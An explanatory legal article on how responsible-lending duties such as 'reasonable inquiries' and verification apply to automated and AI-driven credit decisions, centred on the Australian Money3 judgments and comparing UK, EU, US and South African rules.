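# What "reasonable steps" means when an AI system makes the lending decision

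## The duty to check before lending, and the systems that now do the checking

Responsible-lending law requires a lender to find out about a borrower's finances, check what the borrower has said, and refuse a loan that does not suit the borrower. Australia, the United Kingdom, the European Union, the United States and South Africa each have a version of this law. Lenders now leave much of this work to software, and courts and regulators have had to decide how the duty applies when they do so.

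Between 2019 and 2021 Money3 Loans, an Australian vehicle financier, sold the Micro Motor loan, which offered up to $8,000 for a car and was open even to people whose whole income came from government benefits. Justice McElwaine (2025), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Money3 Loans Pty Ltd (No 3)*, described how the company handled applications. A broker sent in the application, and a Money3 credit analyst assessed it against a product guide, which set a minimum figure for living expenses. Under the guide's "knockout" criteria, poor banking conduct or more than two current payday loans ruled an applicant out. The company's software then compared the applicant's weekly surplus with the repayments. If the surplus was large enough, the analyst issued a pre-approval or, once the details of the car and any warranty insurance were known, the contract itself. After the borrower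 signed, a settlements officer ran the repayment schedule again, compared it with the contract and sent any mismatch back to the analyst.

At Money3, software did the arithmetic and people made the decision, but the figures were not always sensible. The application form that Money3 generated for one borrower showed $0.00 each for food and entertainment, travel, and home utilities. A Money3 witness testified that the company created this form after finishing the assessment, and used the signed copy to verify that the borrower agreed with the expenses.

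### The Australian scheme

Money3's duties are in Chapter 3 of the National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009, which the Federal Register of Legislation lists as in force, in a compilation dated 1 July 2026. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) enforces the Act and explains the duties in *Regulatory Guide 209* (2019). ASIC's *Regulatory tracker 2026* (2026) records the latest change to that guide, on 23 November 2026, which clarified how the duties apply to retirees. Fitzroy Legal Service's legal handbook describes a 2021 exemption from the scheme for certain small-business lending, which can apply even where part of the money goes to the household.

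Section 130 requires the lender to make reasonable inquiries about the borrower's requirements and objectives for the loan and about the borrower's financial situation, and to take reasonable steps to verify that financial situation. It does not require the lender to verify the borrower's requirements or objectives. The government can prescribe particular inquiries and checks by regulation, but Justice McElwaine noted in 2025 that it had not prescribed any. This leaves the lender to choose them and a court to decide afterwards whether the choice was reasonable.

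Sections 128 and 129 add the unsuitability assessment. A lender may not enter the contract, or tell a borrower unconditionally that they qualify, unless it has completed both the section 130 steps and an assessment within the previous 90 days. The lender can start the assessment before finishing its inquiries and checks, but it must finish them before completing the assessment. In the assessment, the lender must specify the period covered and decide whether the loan will be unsuitable for the borrower. The Act does not prescribe a method. On Justice McElwaine's reading, the lender does not have to set out the period and the conclusion in a particular document, though a borrower who asks is entitled to a written copy of the assessment.

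Under section 131, the lender must assess a loan as unsuitable if, at the time of the assessment, it is likely that the borrower could not repay or could repay only with substantial hardship, or that the loan would not meet the borrower's requirements or objectives. If the borrower could repay only by selling their home, the law presumes substantial hardship unless the lender shows otherwise.

The section also limits the evidence to information that the lender had reason to believe was true, or would have had reason to believe if it had made the inquiries and checks that section 130 requires. If a reasonable check would have found a second car loan, that loan is therefore part of the test, whether or not the lender knew about it.

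Finally, section 133 forbids the lender to enter an unsuitable contract. The test is nearly the same as in section 131, but it applies on the day of the contract instead of the day of the assessment. One difference in wording is that the loan must actually meet the borrower's objectives by then, while the test in section 131 is only whether it is likely to. Each of sections 128, 130, 131 and 133 carries its own civil penalty.

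Sections 128 to 130 regulate what a lender does before lending, while section 133 bans unsuitable loans. Much of the Money3 case depended on this distinction. ASIC argued that a lender which had not made proper inquiries, and so worked from unreliable expense figures, had not made a valid assessment either. Justice McElwaine rejected this because the Act lists the inquiries and the assessment as separate obligations and does not prescribe how a lender must use what it has learned. The trial was fully contested and covered five loans to six borrowers. The judge found that Money3's credit analysts had failed to make reasonable inquiries and to take reasonable steps to verify, but held that ASIC had not proved any of its other allegations, including that the loans were unsuitable.

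A lender can breach its duty to check even if no court has found the loan unsuitable. Equally, a borrower's later default does not prove a breach, because the Act's test is what was likely when the lender assessed the loan and when it signed. A lender that relies on software probably faces more legal risk from the duties to check than from the ban on unsuitable loans, because a system built without a check skips it on every file, rather than on the one file where an analyst might miss it.

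### Equivalent duties elsewhere

The UK rules are in *CONC 5.2A Creditworthiness assessment*, part of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rulebook. A firm must make a "reasonable assessment" of creditworthiness that covers both credit risk (the lender's risk of not being repaid) and affordability for the customer. It may lend only if it can demonstrate that it had proper regard to the affordability result. From 15 July 2026 the rules also cover buy-now-pay-later credit, which the FCA's *PS26/1* (2026) defines as interest-free credit repayable within 12 months in 12 or fewer instalments. Lenders must assess every such agreement, even one below £50, according to Mondaq's *Buy now pay later the final furlong*, a commentary on the final rules.

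Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) requires lenders to make a "thorough assessment" of creditworthiness in the interest of the consumer. They must use relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other circumstances, in proportion to the size and risk of the loan. Member states must apply these rules from 20 November 2026, but the directive applies to lenders through national legislation, and much of that was late. According to Open Banking Tracker's *CCD2 Explained*, an industry guide, 23 of the 27 member states missed the 2025 deadline for passing it. The law firm A&L Goodbody reported in May 2026 that Ireland had not yet published its legislation.

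The US duty covers fewer types of loan but requires stricter proof. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Truth in Lending Act has barred lenders from making a residential mortgage loan without a reasonable, good-faith determination that the borrower can repay it. The lender must base that determination on verified and documented information, and confirm income using documents such as tax returns, payroll receipts or bank records. The rule does not cover car loans or personal loans.

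South Africa's National Credit Act of 2005 requires lenders to take reasonable steps to assess whether a borrower understands the risks and costs of the credit, how they have repaid past debts, and what their present means and obligations are. A lender that grants credit without this assessment has lent recklessly under the Act, even if the borrower would have passed it. The Act lets lenders choose their own models and procedures, provided these yield a fair and objective assessment and comply with the affordability regulations.

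### Four kinds of automation

"Automated lending" covers systems that leave very different amounts of work to people.

| Kind | What the software does | What people still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculator | Works out a surplus from figures that staff enter | Gather and check the figures, then decide |
| Rules engine | Applies fixed rules to approve, decline or refer | Write the rules and decide the referred applications |
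| Statistical or machine-learning score | Estimates a probability, usually of missed payments, from the records of past borrowers | Choose the data and the cut-off, and sometimes decide |
| AI agent | Chooses what to ask for, reads the replies and decides | Set the goal and the limits, and decide whatever the agent refers |

Money3 used a calculator. Some of its knockout criteria, such as the number of payday loans, could have gone straight into a rules engine because a computer can count them. To include "poor banking conduct", somebody would first have had to decide how many dishonoured payments, over how many weeks, amount to poor conduct. With a rules engine, people make that judgment when they write the rule rather than when they assess each file. Westpac's home-loan system, the subject of the leading Australian ruling, was a rules engine.

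Nobody writes a score line by line. In a logistic regression, one of the older methods, the estimated probability that a borrower misses payments is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n)}}$$

where each $x$ is a fact about the borrower, such as yearly income or existing debts, and each $b$ is a weight that the computer fits to the outcomes of past loans. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, calls such models interpretable, because a trained person can read the weights and see what each fact contributed. Large neural networks are different. Their many layers of non-linear steps are hard to follow, and lenders have to attach a second method to estimate which inputs mattered. With either sort of model the score becomes a decision only when a person or a rule applies a cut-off to it.

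This kind of score predicts missed payments, which is only part of what the law requires firms to assess. In *Assessing creditworthiness in consumer credit*, the FCA wanted firms to judge both whether customers would repay and whether they could do so "affordably". A borrower who never misses an instalment because they have stopped heating the house is a good credit risk, but they are not repaying affordably.

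With the first three kinds, somebody decides in advance which documents to collect and which checks to run. An AI agent can make those choices itself for each application. It might accept one applicant's payslip, then ask the next for three months of bank statements, find a regular payment to another lender and ask about it. In Australian terms, the agent would be carrying out the section 130 inquiries and verification as well as the assessment, and the steps could differ between borrowers without anyone at the lender having decided that they should.

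There are few figures on how far lenders have gone down this list. FD Capital's *CONC Creditworthiness Assessments in Practice* states that most UK lenders rely on automated assessment at scale, and that nothing in the UK rules prohibits it. The first claim is plausible, but FD Capital, which recruits compliance staff for lenders, offers no data for it. Górski reports that financial institutions often favour simple algorithms that their own staff can work with, but the research behind this dates from 2022.

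The clearest recent report, PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (October 2026), found that banks are letting AI tools score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. Responsible-lending law mostly doesn't cover business borrowers, so the report is better evidence of banks' habits than of their compliance with the duties described here. For US mortgages, Finkelstein's *Wither AI* (June 2026) advised readers not to expect a fully automated loan soon. None of these accounts describes an agent that takes a consumer loan from inquiry to approval on its own.

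### A duty on the lender, with nobody at the desk

Sections 128 to 133 of the Australian Act bind "a licensee", which is usually a company. They do not require a human to read the application. In the Westpac appeal, Justice Lee described the manner of assessment as "left up to a fully informed licensee", and a lender can fairly take that as permission to automate.

The phrase "fully informed" is hard to apply when a system makes the decision. A company ordinarily knows things because its employees do. Suppose a borrower uploads bank statements and the system stores them, but no rule or person ever checks them. The lender holds the information, but it is unclear whether the lender is informed of it or has "reason to believe" anything based on it. Parts of the Act also presuppose staff. Section 47 requires a licensee to ensure that its representatives are trained and competent. That duty suits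 Money3's credit analysts but does little to govern a scoring model, though the same section also requires adequate systems for ensuring compliance.

Regulators have been firm that the lender stays responsible when somebody else does the work. "Responsibility for consumer outcomes cannot be outsourced," ASIC commissioner Alan Kirkland said in June 2026, as Michael West Media's *Australia's car loan trap* (2026) reported. He was talking about brokers and car dealers, and although the principle extends naturally to software, his remark is not a ruling on that. The US position is similar. Finkelstein reports that the SAFE Act, the federal statute on licensing mortgage loan officers, does not require a licence for an AI loan officer, but that other laws and the regulators still call for a responsible person. The EU has gone further by giving applicants a right to human intervention after an automated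 rejection, which Skadden's *EU and UK Drive Consumer Loan Reforms To Boost Protection* (2025) lists among the new directive's protections.

Holding the lender responsible for its software still leaves open how much checking the software had to do, and the Australian Act gives little guidance on this beyond the word "reasonable".

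## What the law means by reasonable

ASIC and Money3 agreed that the company had to do what a reasonable lender in its position would have done, but disagreed about most of the implications. Justice McElwaine treated reasonableness as a question of fact. The court considers what the lender knew or ought to have known about that borrower at the time of the assessment, and compares what the lender did with what a reasonable lender would have done to inform itself. It does not consider how the loan turned out.

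He took the method from the law of negligence, where courts must decide how much care is enough. The classic Australian statement is in *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt*, a 1980 High Court decision about an injured water-skier. Justice Mason held that a court should first ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen a risk of injury. If so, the court decides how that person would have responded by weighing the size of the risk and the probability of harm against the "expense, difficulty and inconvenience" of preventing it and any conflicting responsibilities. Lawyers call this the Shirt calculus. In lending, the harm is a loan that the borrower cannot repay, or can repay only by going without necessities, and the precaution is another question or check.

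ASIC argued that Money3 had to ask about variable expenses. It relied on the Explanatory Memorandum, the government's published notes on the bill, which listed variable expenses among the matters that a lender's inquiries "could ordinarily include". The judge refused to treat this guidance as a rule, partly because Parliament had already given the government the power to prescribe inquiries by regulation.

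He also warned against "retrospective over-specificity", a term Justice Hayne had used in an earlier High Court case. It means describing the duty in such detail, once the failure is known, that the breach follows automatically. Software probably makes this more tempting, because after almost any bad loan somebody can write a rule that would have stopped it.

### No duty to find the best steps

In setting out the limits of the duty, Justice McElwaine drew on the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Firstmac Limited* (2024), a contested ruling about marketing investments. Firstmac, a non-bank lender, promoted a managed fund called High Livez to customers who held its term deposits. The deposits carried a government guarantee of up to $250,000 and normally ran for two years or less. The fund could lose money, and its recommended minimum term was three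 to five years. The fund's issuer had excluded customers who wanted a capital guarantee or a short investment, and Firstmac had to take reasonable steps to keep its marketing consistent with that. Justice Downes held that Firstmac had failed to do so, and ASIC (2025) summarised the court as finding that the steps it did take were "wholly inadequate".

Along the way Justice Downes collected what earlier judges had said about other "reasonable steps" duties in corporations law:

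- What is reasonable depends on the business, its complexity and its procedures.
- The court looks at the whole framework of contracts, policies and procedures.
- Nobody has to find the optimal steps, or take every reasonable step.
- Pointing to a step that the defendant left out is a useful test, but the question is whether the steps it took were reasonable in their totality.

Justice McElwaine found this summary useful by analogy, but noted that the two statutes have very different purposes. He added that section 130 does not require exhaustive inquiries, and that a lender does not breach it merely because it could have asked more questions.

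This gives an automated lender some leeway. A crude income check may be acceptable if the system refers doubtful cases to a person who examines them properly. But the lender has no such leeway if the system does nothing to look into an important part of the borrower's finances, because then there are no steps to assess as reasonable.

In *Firstmac*, Justice Downes also held that only steps taken before the marketing went out could count, so warnings printed in the marketing documents did not qualify. Section 130 sets a similar order, so a program that spots bad loans after approval comes too late under the standard duties.

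A later case under the same investment law suggests that gathering information is not enough either. The Federal Court ordered Australian Unity, a fund manager, to pay $7.125 million for failing to take reasonable steps to keep a fund within its target market. The lawyers Pallone, Daley and Hundy (2026) concluded in *$7.125m penalty for DDO breaches* that issuing a questionnaire does not by itself satisfy the duty. An online loan application is also a questionnaire, so by inference the same reasoning would apply to a lender that never looks at the answers.

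### Why industry practice does not settle the matter

Courts usually learn what a reasonable business does by hearing evidence of what comparable businesses do, but that evidence does not bind them. The authority for this is *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), in which the High Court held that judges, not the medical profession, set the standard of care for doctors. Chief Justice Gleeson later explained that professional practice will often be the main basis for a decision, and sometimes the only one, but the court remains responsible for deciding.

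ASIC tried to prove industry practice in *Money3* through one expert, Michael Hartman, a consultant with more than 30 years in credit risk. His 232-page report measured Money3 against the "minimum expectations" of "reasonable and prudent" lenders, and against an "execution framework" of eight elements that included policy, training and monitoring. Hartman defined reasonable practices as those he knew to be common, and prudent ones as those he considered compliant.

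In cross-examination he accepted that the report did not identify the lenders he had in mind. He said non-disclosure agreements prevented him from describing what particular lenders had done. Justice McElwaine called the opinions "impenetrable" and the reasoning circular, and declined to make findings based on the report. Most of ASIC's detailed list of required steps came from the report, so that part of the list also failed.

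The judge said he would ordinarily have expected the evidence to include industry codes, published guidance on good practice, or testimony from comparable lenders with data on what they did at the time. A regulator that wants to show that lenders commonly run a particular automated check would presumably need the same kind of evidence. This evidence could be difficult to get because lenders treat their credit systems as confidential. Hartman's non-disclosure agreements are a typical example.

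ASIC's case did not fail when it lost its expert. The judge reasoned that the duty is in ordinary language and that some failures are obvious without expert help. His examples included making no inquiry about a borrower's finances, failing to ask why the borrower had listed no expenses, and missing a material difference between declared income and the records of Centrelink, the government benefits agency. He also treated a lender's own policies as evidence of what was reasonable. If Money3 ignored a check required by its own training material for analysts, that supported a finding of breach.

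A very simple program can detect two of the failures the judge considered obvious, the empty expenses field and the income that does not match. Using internal policies is awkward in one respect, because a lender that writes an ambitious policy gives the regulator evidence to use against it. But the policy is only evidence, and the court would still decide for itself what was reasonable if a lender had no written policy.

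### Larger loans, poorer borrowers

The same check can be excessive for one borrower and inadequate for another. ASIC's Regulatory Guide 209, *Credit licensing* (2019), calls this "scalability". The guide does not bind lenders or courts. ASIC gives most weight to how much of the borrower's available income the new repayments would take, because that determines how much damage an error in the figures can do. Signs that a lender should check more closely include a very small surplus, several recent debts, an account that is often overdrawn, and income that the borrower withdraws almost as soon as it arrives.

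Two of the guide's invented examples show why the size of the loan is a poor substitute for this test. Ahmed wants a home loan, one of the largest loans a consumer takes out. His rent and regular savings together already exceed the repayments, and the rent will stop when he buys, so the lender can reasonably skip a closer look at his other spending. Jackson, who lives in a remote area, wants to lease a fridge, a couch, a television and a phone from a truck, for $60 a week in total. Each lease looks trivial, but he mentions running short before payday, and after reading his bank statements the lender agrees only to the fridge. A rules engine that set the depth of checking by the amount borrowed would check Ahmed more closely than Jackson, even though Jackson's application needs the closer look.

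Money3 relied in court on the modest size of its loans. Justice McElwaine accepted that this was relevant, but weighed it against the borrowers' vulnerability and their dependence on benefits for practically all of their income. Under the Shirt calculus, a small loan limits the sum at stake, but a borrower with no money to spare is more likely to be harmed by it, and to be harmed more seriously.

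Since 10 June 2025, buy-now-pay-later credit in Australia has had its own lighter version of the duties (ASIC, 2025). A provider must elect to use it, or the standard duties apply, according to the law firm JWS (2025). Under ASIC's *Low cost credit contracts* (2025), a provider using the lighter version must decide what is reasonable by considering the nature of the product, its target market, whether the borrower is financially vulnerable, and the provider's procedures for preventing or mitigating unaffordable lending. These factors generally reduce the checking required, but they can increase it, for example when large repayments fall due over a short period.

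The government has set minimum requirements for every contract, wherever it falls on the sliding scale. The provider must seek information that it reasonably believes to be substantially correct about the borrower's income, spending and certain existing debts, and must also seek a credit report. If the borrower's contracts with that provider total less than $2,000, the report need only cover matters such as defaults, insolvency and court proceedings. If they total $2,000 or more, it must also cover the borrower's other credit liabilities. For a contract of up to $2,000, the law presumes that the credit meets the borrower's requirements and objectives, but not that the borrower can afford it.

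UK and EU law also scale the assessment, and do so more explicitly. The FCA's rules make its extent proportionate to the circumstances of each case, and the EU directive ties it to the size and risk of the loan. In Australia, outside buy now, pay later, the scaling comes from the word "reasonable" and ASIC's guidance on it. All three systems require some assessment, however small the loan.

### South Africa: reasonable steps to assess

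South African law also uses the phrase "reasonable steps", but applies it to the assessment itself. Section 81, as printed in acts.co.za's *National Credit Act, 2005* (2005), forbids a lender to enter a credit agreement without first taking "reasonable steps to assess" the borrower. The Australian Act requires the lender's inquiries and verification to be reasonable but leaves the method of assessment open.

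Section 82, also reproduced by acts.co.za, lets the lender choose its method. Its phrase "evaluative mechanisms or models and procedures" easily covers a rules engine or a scoring model. The original Act did not define a reasonable step, and a 2014 amendment added the link to the affordability regulations. Section 82 requires the minister to make those regulations, whereas the equivalent Australian power is optional.

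A lender's duty to take reasonable steps goes beyond the regulations. Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr's *From promise to peril* describes a case about a lender called Chaity Investments, in which the court considered an exemption in the regulations for certain mortgages. The court held that section 81 applied regardless of the exemption, and that the question was whether the lender had taken reasonable steps. The account of the ruling concerns the lender's duty to assess and does not discuss computer approvals.

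The wording matters when an automated lender has good data but a bad model. Suppose the system collects accurate bank statements but ignores the borrower's rent when it weighs them. An Australian court that followed *Money3* could find that the lender had made its inquiries and checks, and would have to ask separately whether the loan was unsuitable. A South African court could find a breach because the model did not produce the fair and objective assessment that section 82 requires.

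### Does cheaper checking raise the standard?

If the cost of a precaution helps to decide whether the law requires it, then lenders that automate may have raised the standard against themselves. The argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a check is reasonable depends partly on what it costs.
2. Software makes thorough checking cheap.
3. A lender that uses software must therefore check more thoroughly than one that does not.

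This is an inference from the authorities. Neither *Money3* nor *Firstmac* adopts it.

The link between reasonableness and cost has the firmest support, because expense is one of the things that Justice Mason told courts to weigh. A simple formula shows how it enters. A check is worth making if

$$B < (p_0 - p_1)L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the check per application, $p_0$ is the chance of an unaffordable loan without it, $p_1$ is the chance with it, and $L$ is the harm that such a loan does. Take some invented figures. If the check cuts the chance by one percentage point and the harm is $3,000, the check is worth $30 per application. A lender could defend leaving it out if it took $40 of an analyst's time. At $2 the defence is much harder. Courts do not work this way, and Mason's test leaves room for considerations with no price, but the direction is the same.

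Regulatory guidance also suggests this. ASIC expects reasonable steps to change as new sources of information become available or more accessible, and names open banking, which lets borrowers share their account data electronically, as something that will affect the cost. But it says in the same guide that it does not expect lenders to use any particular source. The nearest thing to judicial support is a short passage in *Money3*. The company argued that it would not have been feasible to rebuild each borrower's expenses from bank statements. Justice McElwaine replied that this might not have been necessary, but that reasonable inquiries at least required "some comparison" between the declared expenses and the data available.

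It is less certain that software makes thorough checking cheap. It cuts the cost of collecting and sorting information, but somebody still has to deal with what it finds. Money3 already received bank data that an outside company, illion, had sorted into categories. One of Money3's witnesses testified that the categories were often wrong and that analysts relied much more on the plain list of transactions.

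The obvious difficulty with using a program to find undeclared debts is false alarms. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 applicants have a debt they did not declare, and that the program catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the other applicants. The lender will get 180 correct alerts and 980 false ones. If a person spends 15 minutes checking each alert, at $60 an hour, the lender pays $17,400, which is $1.74 per application or about $97 for each hidden debt found. On these figures, false alarms do not make checking expensive. They become a serious problem if the lender saves the $17,400 by declining everyone the program flags, because 980 people then lose a loan because of an error.

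The stronger objection to a higher standard of checking is that it could exclude people who can repay. ASIC wants the duties to balance preventing unsuitable loans against keeping credit available to these people, and does not think past repayment trouble should bar a borrower from an appropriate loan. ASIC also says that, for buy now, pay later, financial vulnerability may call for more inquiries but should not lead to automatic refusal. A higher standard is therefore consistent with the guidance only if lenders respond to an alert by asking questions rather than automatically refusing the loan. These inquiries would still cost money, but much less than having a person read every file.

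Privacy counts as a conflicting responsibility in the Shirt calculus. A program that can read two years of transactions will see medical bills and donations as well as debts, and this is no less intrusive because the program is cheap to run. ASIC accepts that lenders should take privacy, consent and data security into account, but does not regard them as a barrier to obtaining information. In one of its examples, a lender lets borrowers choose between giving a data service access to their accounts and supplying the statements themselves. Privacy is therefore a good reason to limit what a lender collects, but a weak reason to ignore statements the borrower has already handed over.

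A stronger objection to the argument is that the courts have refused to demand perfection. If a lender had to run every check that cost next to nothing, its duty would grow with each new piece of software and would soon become a duty to take all reasonable steps, which both judges rejected. A low price removes one excuse for omitting a check, but it does not show that the check would have given the lender useful information about the borrower, or that the lender's other steps were inadequate without it.

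Under the buy-now-pay-later rules, software that limits harm after lending begins can even replace some of the checks a provider makes beforehand. ASIC's list of procedures that may reduce those checks includes monitoring creditworthiness in real time during the contract and suspending a borrower's access to credit when payments fall behind.

A further question is whether the standard rises only for lenders that automate. Under the *Money3* test, the court imagines a reasonable lender with the defendant's known characteristics, and owning a capable system looks like one of them. But a higher standard for owners alone would reward lenders for continuing to use paper. It would also be hard to reconcile with ASIC's view that borrowers should expect any lender they approach to consider a similar level of information. The better reading is probably that the standard rises for all lenders as a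 tool becomes common and affordable, because a court asks what a reasonable lender would have done and not only what this one had installed. A small lender could still argue that it could not afford the tool.

The argument therefore does not establish a general rule that automated lenders must check more. It is much stronger where the lender already holds the relevant data and its software could compare two figures in it at almost no cost. Expense, difficulty and privacy then do little to justify skipping the comparison, so the lender has to argue that it would not have helped.

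## Verification: using the information the lender holds

Money3 held that kind of data on all six borrowers because it required 90 days of bank statements with every application. Almost all of ASIC's successful claims concerned what the analysts then did with those statements.

A lender verifies a borrower's finances by collecting information, reading it, checking it against what the borrower declared, and acting on any mismatch. Each step can happen without the next. A system can store a statement that nobody opens, an analyst can search a statement for dishonoured payments without adding up the spending, and a program can record a mismatch in a log that nobody reads. In each case, the lender could truthfully tell a regulator that it obtains bank statements for every loan.

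### One application at Money3

All the borrowers received Centrelink benefits. Each loan provided $8,000 for a used car and roughly $3,000 for fees and warranty insurance. Justice McElwaine examined the loans one by one, starting with a single mother of three children under eight, whom he called Consumer 1.

In April 2019 a broker sent Money3 a form that listed the applicant's monthly income as $5,600, her living expenses as $1,000 and her rent as $840. These figures implied that she had $3,760 left over each month, which the judge called "a remarkable amount for a Centrelink recipient!" She had not filled in the form, and the broker had not asked her to check it. The broker had also left blank the questions about whether it had verified her income and believed the information.

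Money3's analyst, Steven McAuley, did not rely on the broker's income figure. He used Centrelink's own statement, which put her income at about $940 a week once he included maintenance payments. For her everyday expenses he used preset amounts. His calculation of her weekly surplus was

$$939.04 - (200 + 150 + 220 + 57.02) = 312.02$$

The $200 for living expenses and the $150 for three children came from Money3's product guide. The $220 for rent and the $57.02 for repaying an advance came from the Centrelink statement. The loan repayments would be about $108 a week, so she seemed able to afford them nearly three times over.

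Her bank statements did not fit this calculation. The broker's form had put her living expenses at about $250 a week, but withdrawals came to $1,152.24 in the week from 8 April and $961.04 in the week after. Neither figure includes rent, which Centrelink deducted before paying her. McAuley had opened the statements and recorded "banking ok", but he was looking for bad conduct. In a compulsory examination by ASIC, he said that analysts "weren't advised to review bank statements for expenses". Money3's written policies required them to do so, and the company told ASIC in 2021 that it verified declared expenses against bank statements.

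Justice McElwaine expected only a rough calculation of whether the withdrawals broadly supported the declared amount. If they had, verification would have been complete. Money3 replied that its preset amounts came to $350 a week, more than the $250 on the form. He rejected this because nobody had taken any step to test the $250 figure. Adding 40% to the declared amount does not help much if a borrower is spending four times what she declared.

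Software did cause one error on this file. The form that Money3 later sent her to sign listed her expenses as $0.00 because of what a manager called "a glitch in the system", which failed to copy the analyst's figures across. The glitch did not affect the assessment. She signed the form with the error in it, and so did the second borrower when the same thing happened to her. A signature on a form that the lender filled in is therefore weak evidence that the figures are right. The EU's Court of Justice has likewise held that a borrower's unsupported declarations may not be enough.

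The other files had the same problem. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Money3 Loans Pty Ltd (Penalty)* (2026), Justice McElwaine of the Federal Court of Australia went back over what each borrower had declared and what a quick look at the bank data would have shown. The table combines figures from his two judgments.

| Borrower | Living expenses declared | Spending in the bank statements |
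| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer 1 | $1,000 a month | $1,152 and $961 in successive weeks |
| Consumer 2 | $250 a week | About $2,396 a month |
| Consumer 3 | $1,100 a month | $907 in the week before the application |
| Consumers 4 and 5 (a couple) | Nothing except rent | Large, regular cash withdrawals |
| Consumer 6 | $322.50 a week | About $485 and $540 in two separate weeks |

Four analysts handled these loans. The analyst on Consumer 3's file had collected her statements, read part of them and raised a query about some payments, but he did not follow it up. The court declared this a failure to make reasonable inquiries, in addition to the failure to check her declared expenses.

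### What ASIC failed to prove

ASIC lost most of its case, in which the judge counted 83 separate contentions about the loans alone. He rejected the claims about the unsuitability assessments and the loans themselves, as well as the claim that Money3 had failed to train its analysts or take reasonable steps to make them comply. He also held that Money3 did not need a signed statement of expenses from Consumer 1, because it already had better evidence in the bank and Centrelink records.

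The claim that her loan was unsuitable failed for lack of proof. ASIC first put her expenses at $1,409 a week, using a reconstruction in her affidavit. In cross-examination she accepted that a solicitor had prepared the reconstruction, and she could not explain the figures. In closing submissions ASIC switched to $1,719 a week, the average of the withdrawals plus the Centrelink deductions. The judge ruled that this was a new case, and that a regulator seeking penalties must keep to the case it has pleaded. He did not find that she could comfortably afford the loan. She made her repayments for nine months and then told Money3 that she was in hardship.

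Some of the spending also had an innocent explanation. In December 2018 Consumer 1 had received $10,000 from her former partner as part of their separation, and she had spent it by April, so her expenses were likely to fall afterwards. The payment arrived before the period covered by the bank statements, and nothing else in the file revealed it, so the judge did not blame Money3 for missing it.

If Money3 had asked her about the mismatch, her answer might have supported the loan. A lender whose program automatically declined her would never have learned about the $10,000.

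### The penalty

In April 2026 the Federal Court of Australia ordered Money3 to pay $1.55 million. ASIC had asked for $4 million, Money3 had proposed no more than $500,000, and the theoretical maximum was $53.1 million. Justice McElwaine set $300,000 for each of four loans and $350,000 for the loan to Consumers 4 and 5. Money3 had also failed to ask those two consumers whether they wanted to borrow the application and broker's fees.

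The judge called the failures "basic". The analysts had reliable data, the comparison was easy, the discrepancies were large, and the borrowers were vulnerable. In Money3's favour, it had no earlier breaches, and ASIC had not shown that senior managers knew about the problem. The absence of any proven loss counted neither for nor against the company. The judge did not accept ASIC's argument that Money3 had saved staff time by skipping the checks, because ASIC had not produced evidence on costs.

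Money3's response to losing the case did not reduce the penalty. In November 2025 its parent company, Solvar, issued a policy under which analysts would not verify discretionary expenses or specifically verify most essential ones. Where a borrower supplied bank statements, analysts would apply a "sense-check" to the declared figures. The judge found this inadequate because Solvar had not explained how to perform a sense-check or given any examples. A programmer asked to automate the policy would have had the same problem, because someone would have to decide how large a difference between the declared figures and the bank statements counts, over how many weeks, and what happens when the system finds one.

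ASIC asked the court to order Money3 to put "appropriate systems, policies and procedures" in place and have an independent expert confirm that it had. The judge refused, partly because the wording was too vague and partly because the Act leaves the lender to decide what is reasonable.

### From analysts to software

People made all these assessments, so applying *Money3* to an automated lender is an inference. It is fairly safe on the central point, because the judge asked what a reasonable lender would have done with the data it had, and his answer did not depend on whether a person or a machine did the calculations.

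The check he described is also simple enough to automate. Consumer 2's accounts show how it could work. Over 90 days, withdrawals from her main account came to $12,662.86, of which $5,474.42 consisted of transfers to what was probably her own savings account. Her average weekly spending was therefore

$$\frac{12{,}662.86 - 5{,}474.42}{90/7} \approx 559$$

dollars, more than twice the $250 she had declared. The judge would not let ASIC use this average to prove that her loan was unsuitable. It was outside the pleaded case, and it did not reveal which expenses she could give up. But as a reason to ask her a question before approving the loan, it is more than the rough comparison he required.

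Money3 objected that nobody can tell from a bank statement what a borrower bought with cash, or whether every withdrawal was a regular expense. Software cannot tell either. Justice McElwaine answered that Money3 had never asked its borrowers to separate essential from optional spending, so it could not use the lack of that breakdown in the statements as an excuse. Many entries were clear anyway, since they named supermarkets and petrol stations.

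An automated lender would probably be in a worse position than Money3 when a court set the penalty. Money3 argued that its breaches were isolated errors among more than 11,000 similar loans in 2019 alone, and the judge agreed that ASIC had not established a systemic failure. A lender whose program never compared the figures could hardly argue that its breaches were isolated. But the penalty would not necessarily be proportional to the number of loans. In 2015, when the maximum penalties were lower, the court ordered Make It Mine Finance to pay $500,000 for responsible-lending failures that affected more than 20,000 contracts.

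### The customer who told his bank he was gambling

Commonwealth Bank received the important information in a phone call. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (2020), the bank admitted all the breaches, and Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia decided the case on facts agreed by both sides.

David Harris, a roofer, earned about $70,000 a year before overtime and had a credit card limit of $27,100. On 21 October 2016 he was speaking to the bank about something else when an employee told him he had conditional approval for a higher limit. He replied that he had a gambling problem and used the card to gamble. She suggested he decline the offer. He said he would accept an increase eventually, "but not just yet I want to sort my gambling stuff out first".

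The bank did not formally record what he had said, and the information did not reach its credit decision systems. Ten days later it sent him a letter inviting him to apply for a higher limit, and on 1 December it sent another offering $35,100. The second letter came with a pre-filled form on which he only had to tick boxes, including one to confirm that his job paid at least $106,000 a year. He ticked them, and on 20 January 2017 the bank approved the increase without asking him anything further. Between 23 May and 20 June he used the card to spend about $47,882 on gambling.

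The bank admitted that it should have asked Harris whether he still had a gambling problem and verified whether he was still gambling with the card. It also admitted that the increase was unsuitable, because he had wanted to stop gambling before accepting any increase. These admissions go further than anything ASIC proved in *Money3*. But the breach concerned what Harris wanted from the credit, and the bank did not admit that he could not afford it. The admissions also did not cover the income box, although $106,000 was far above his basic pay.

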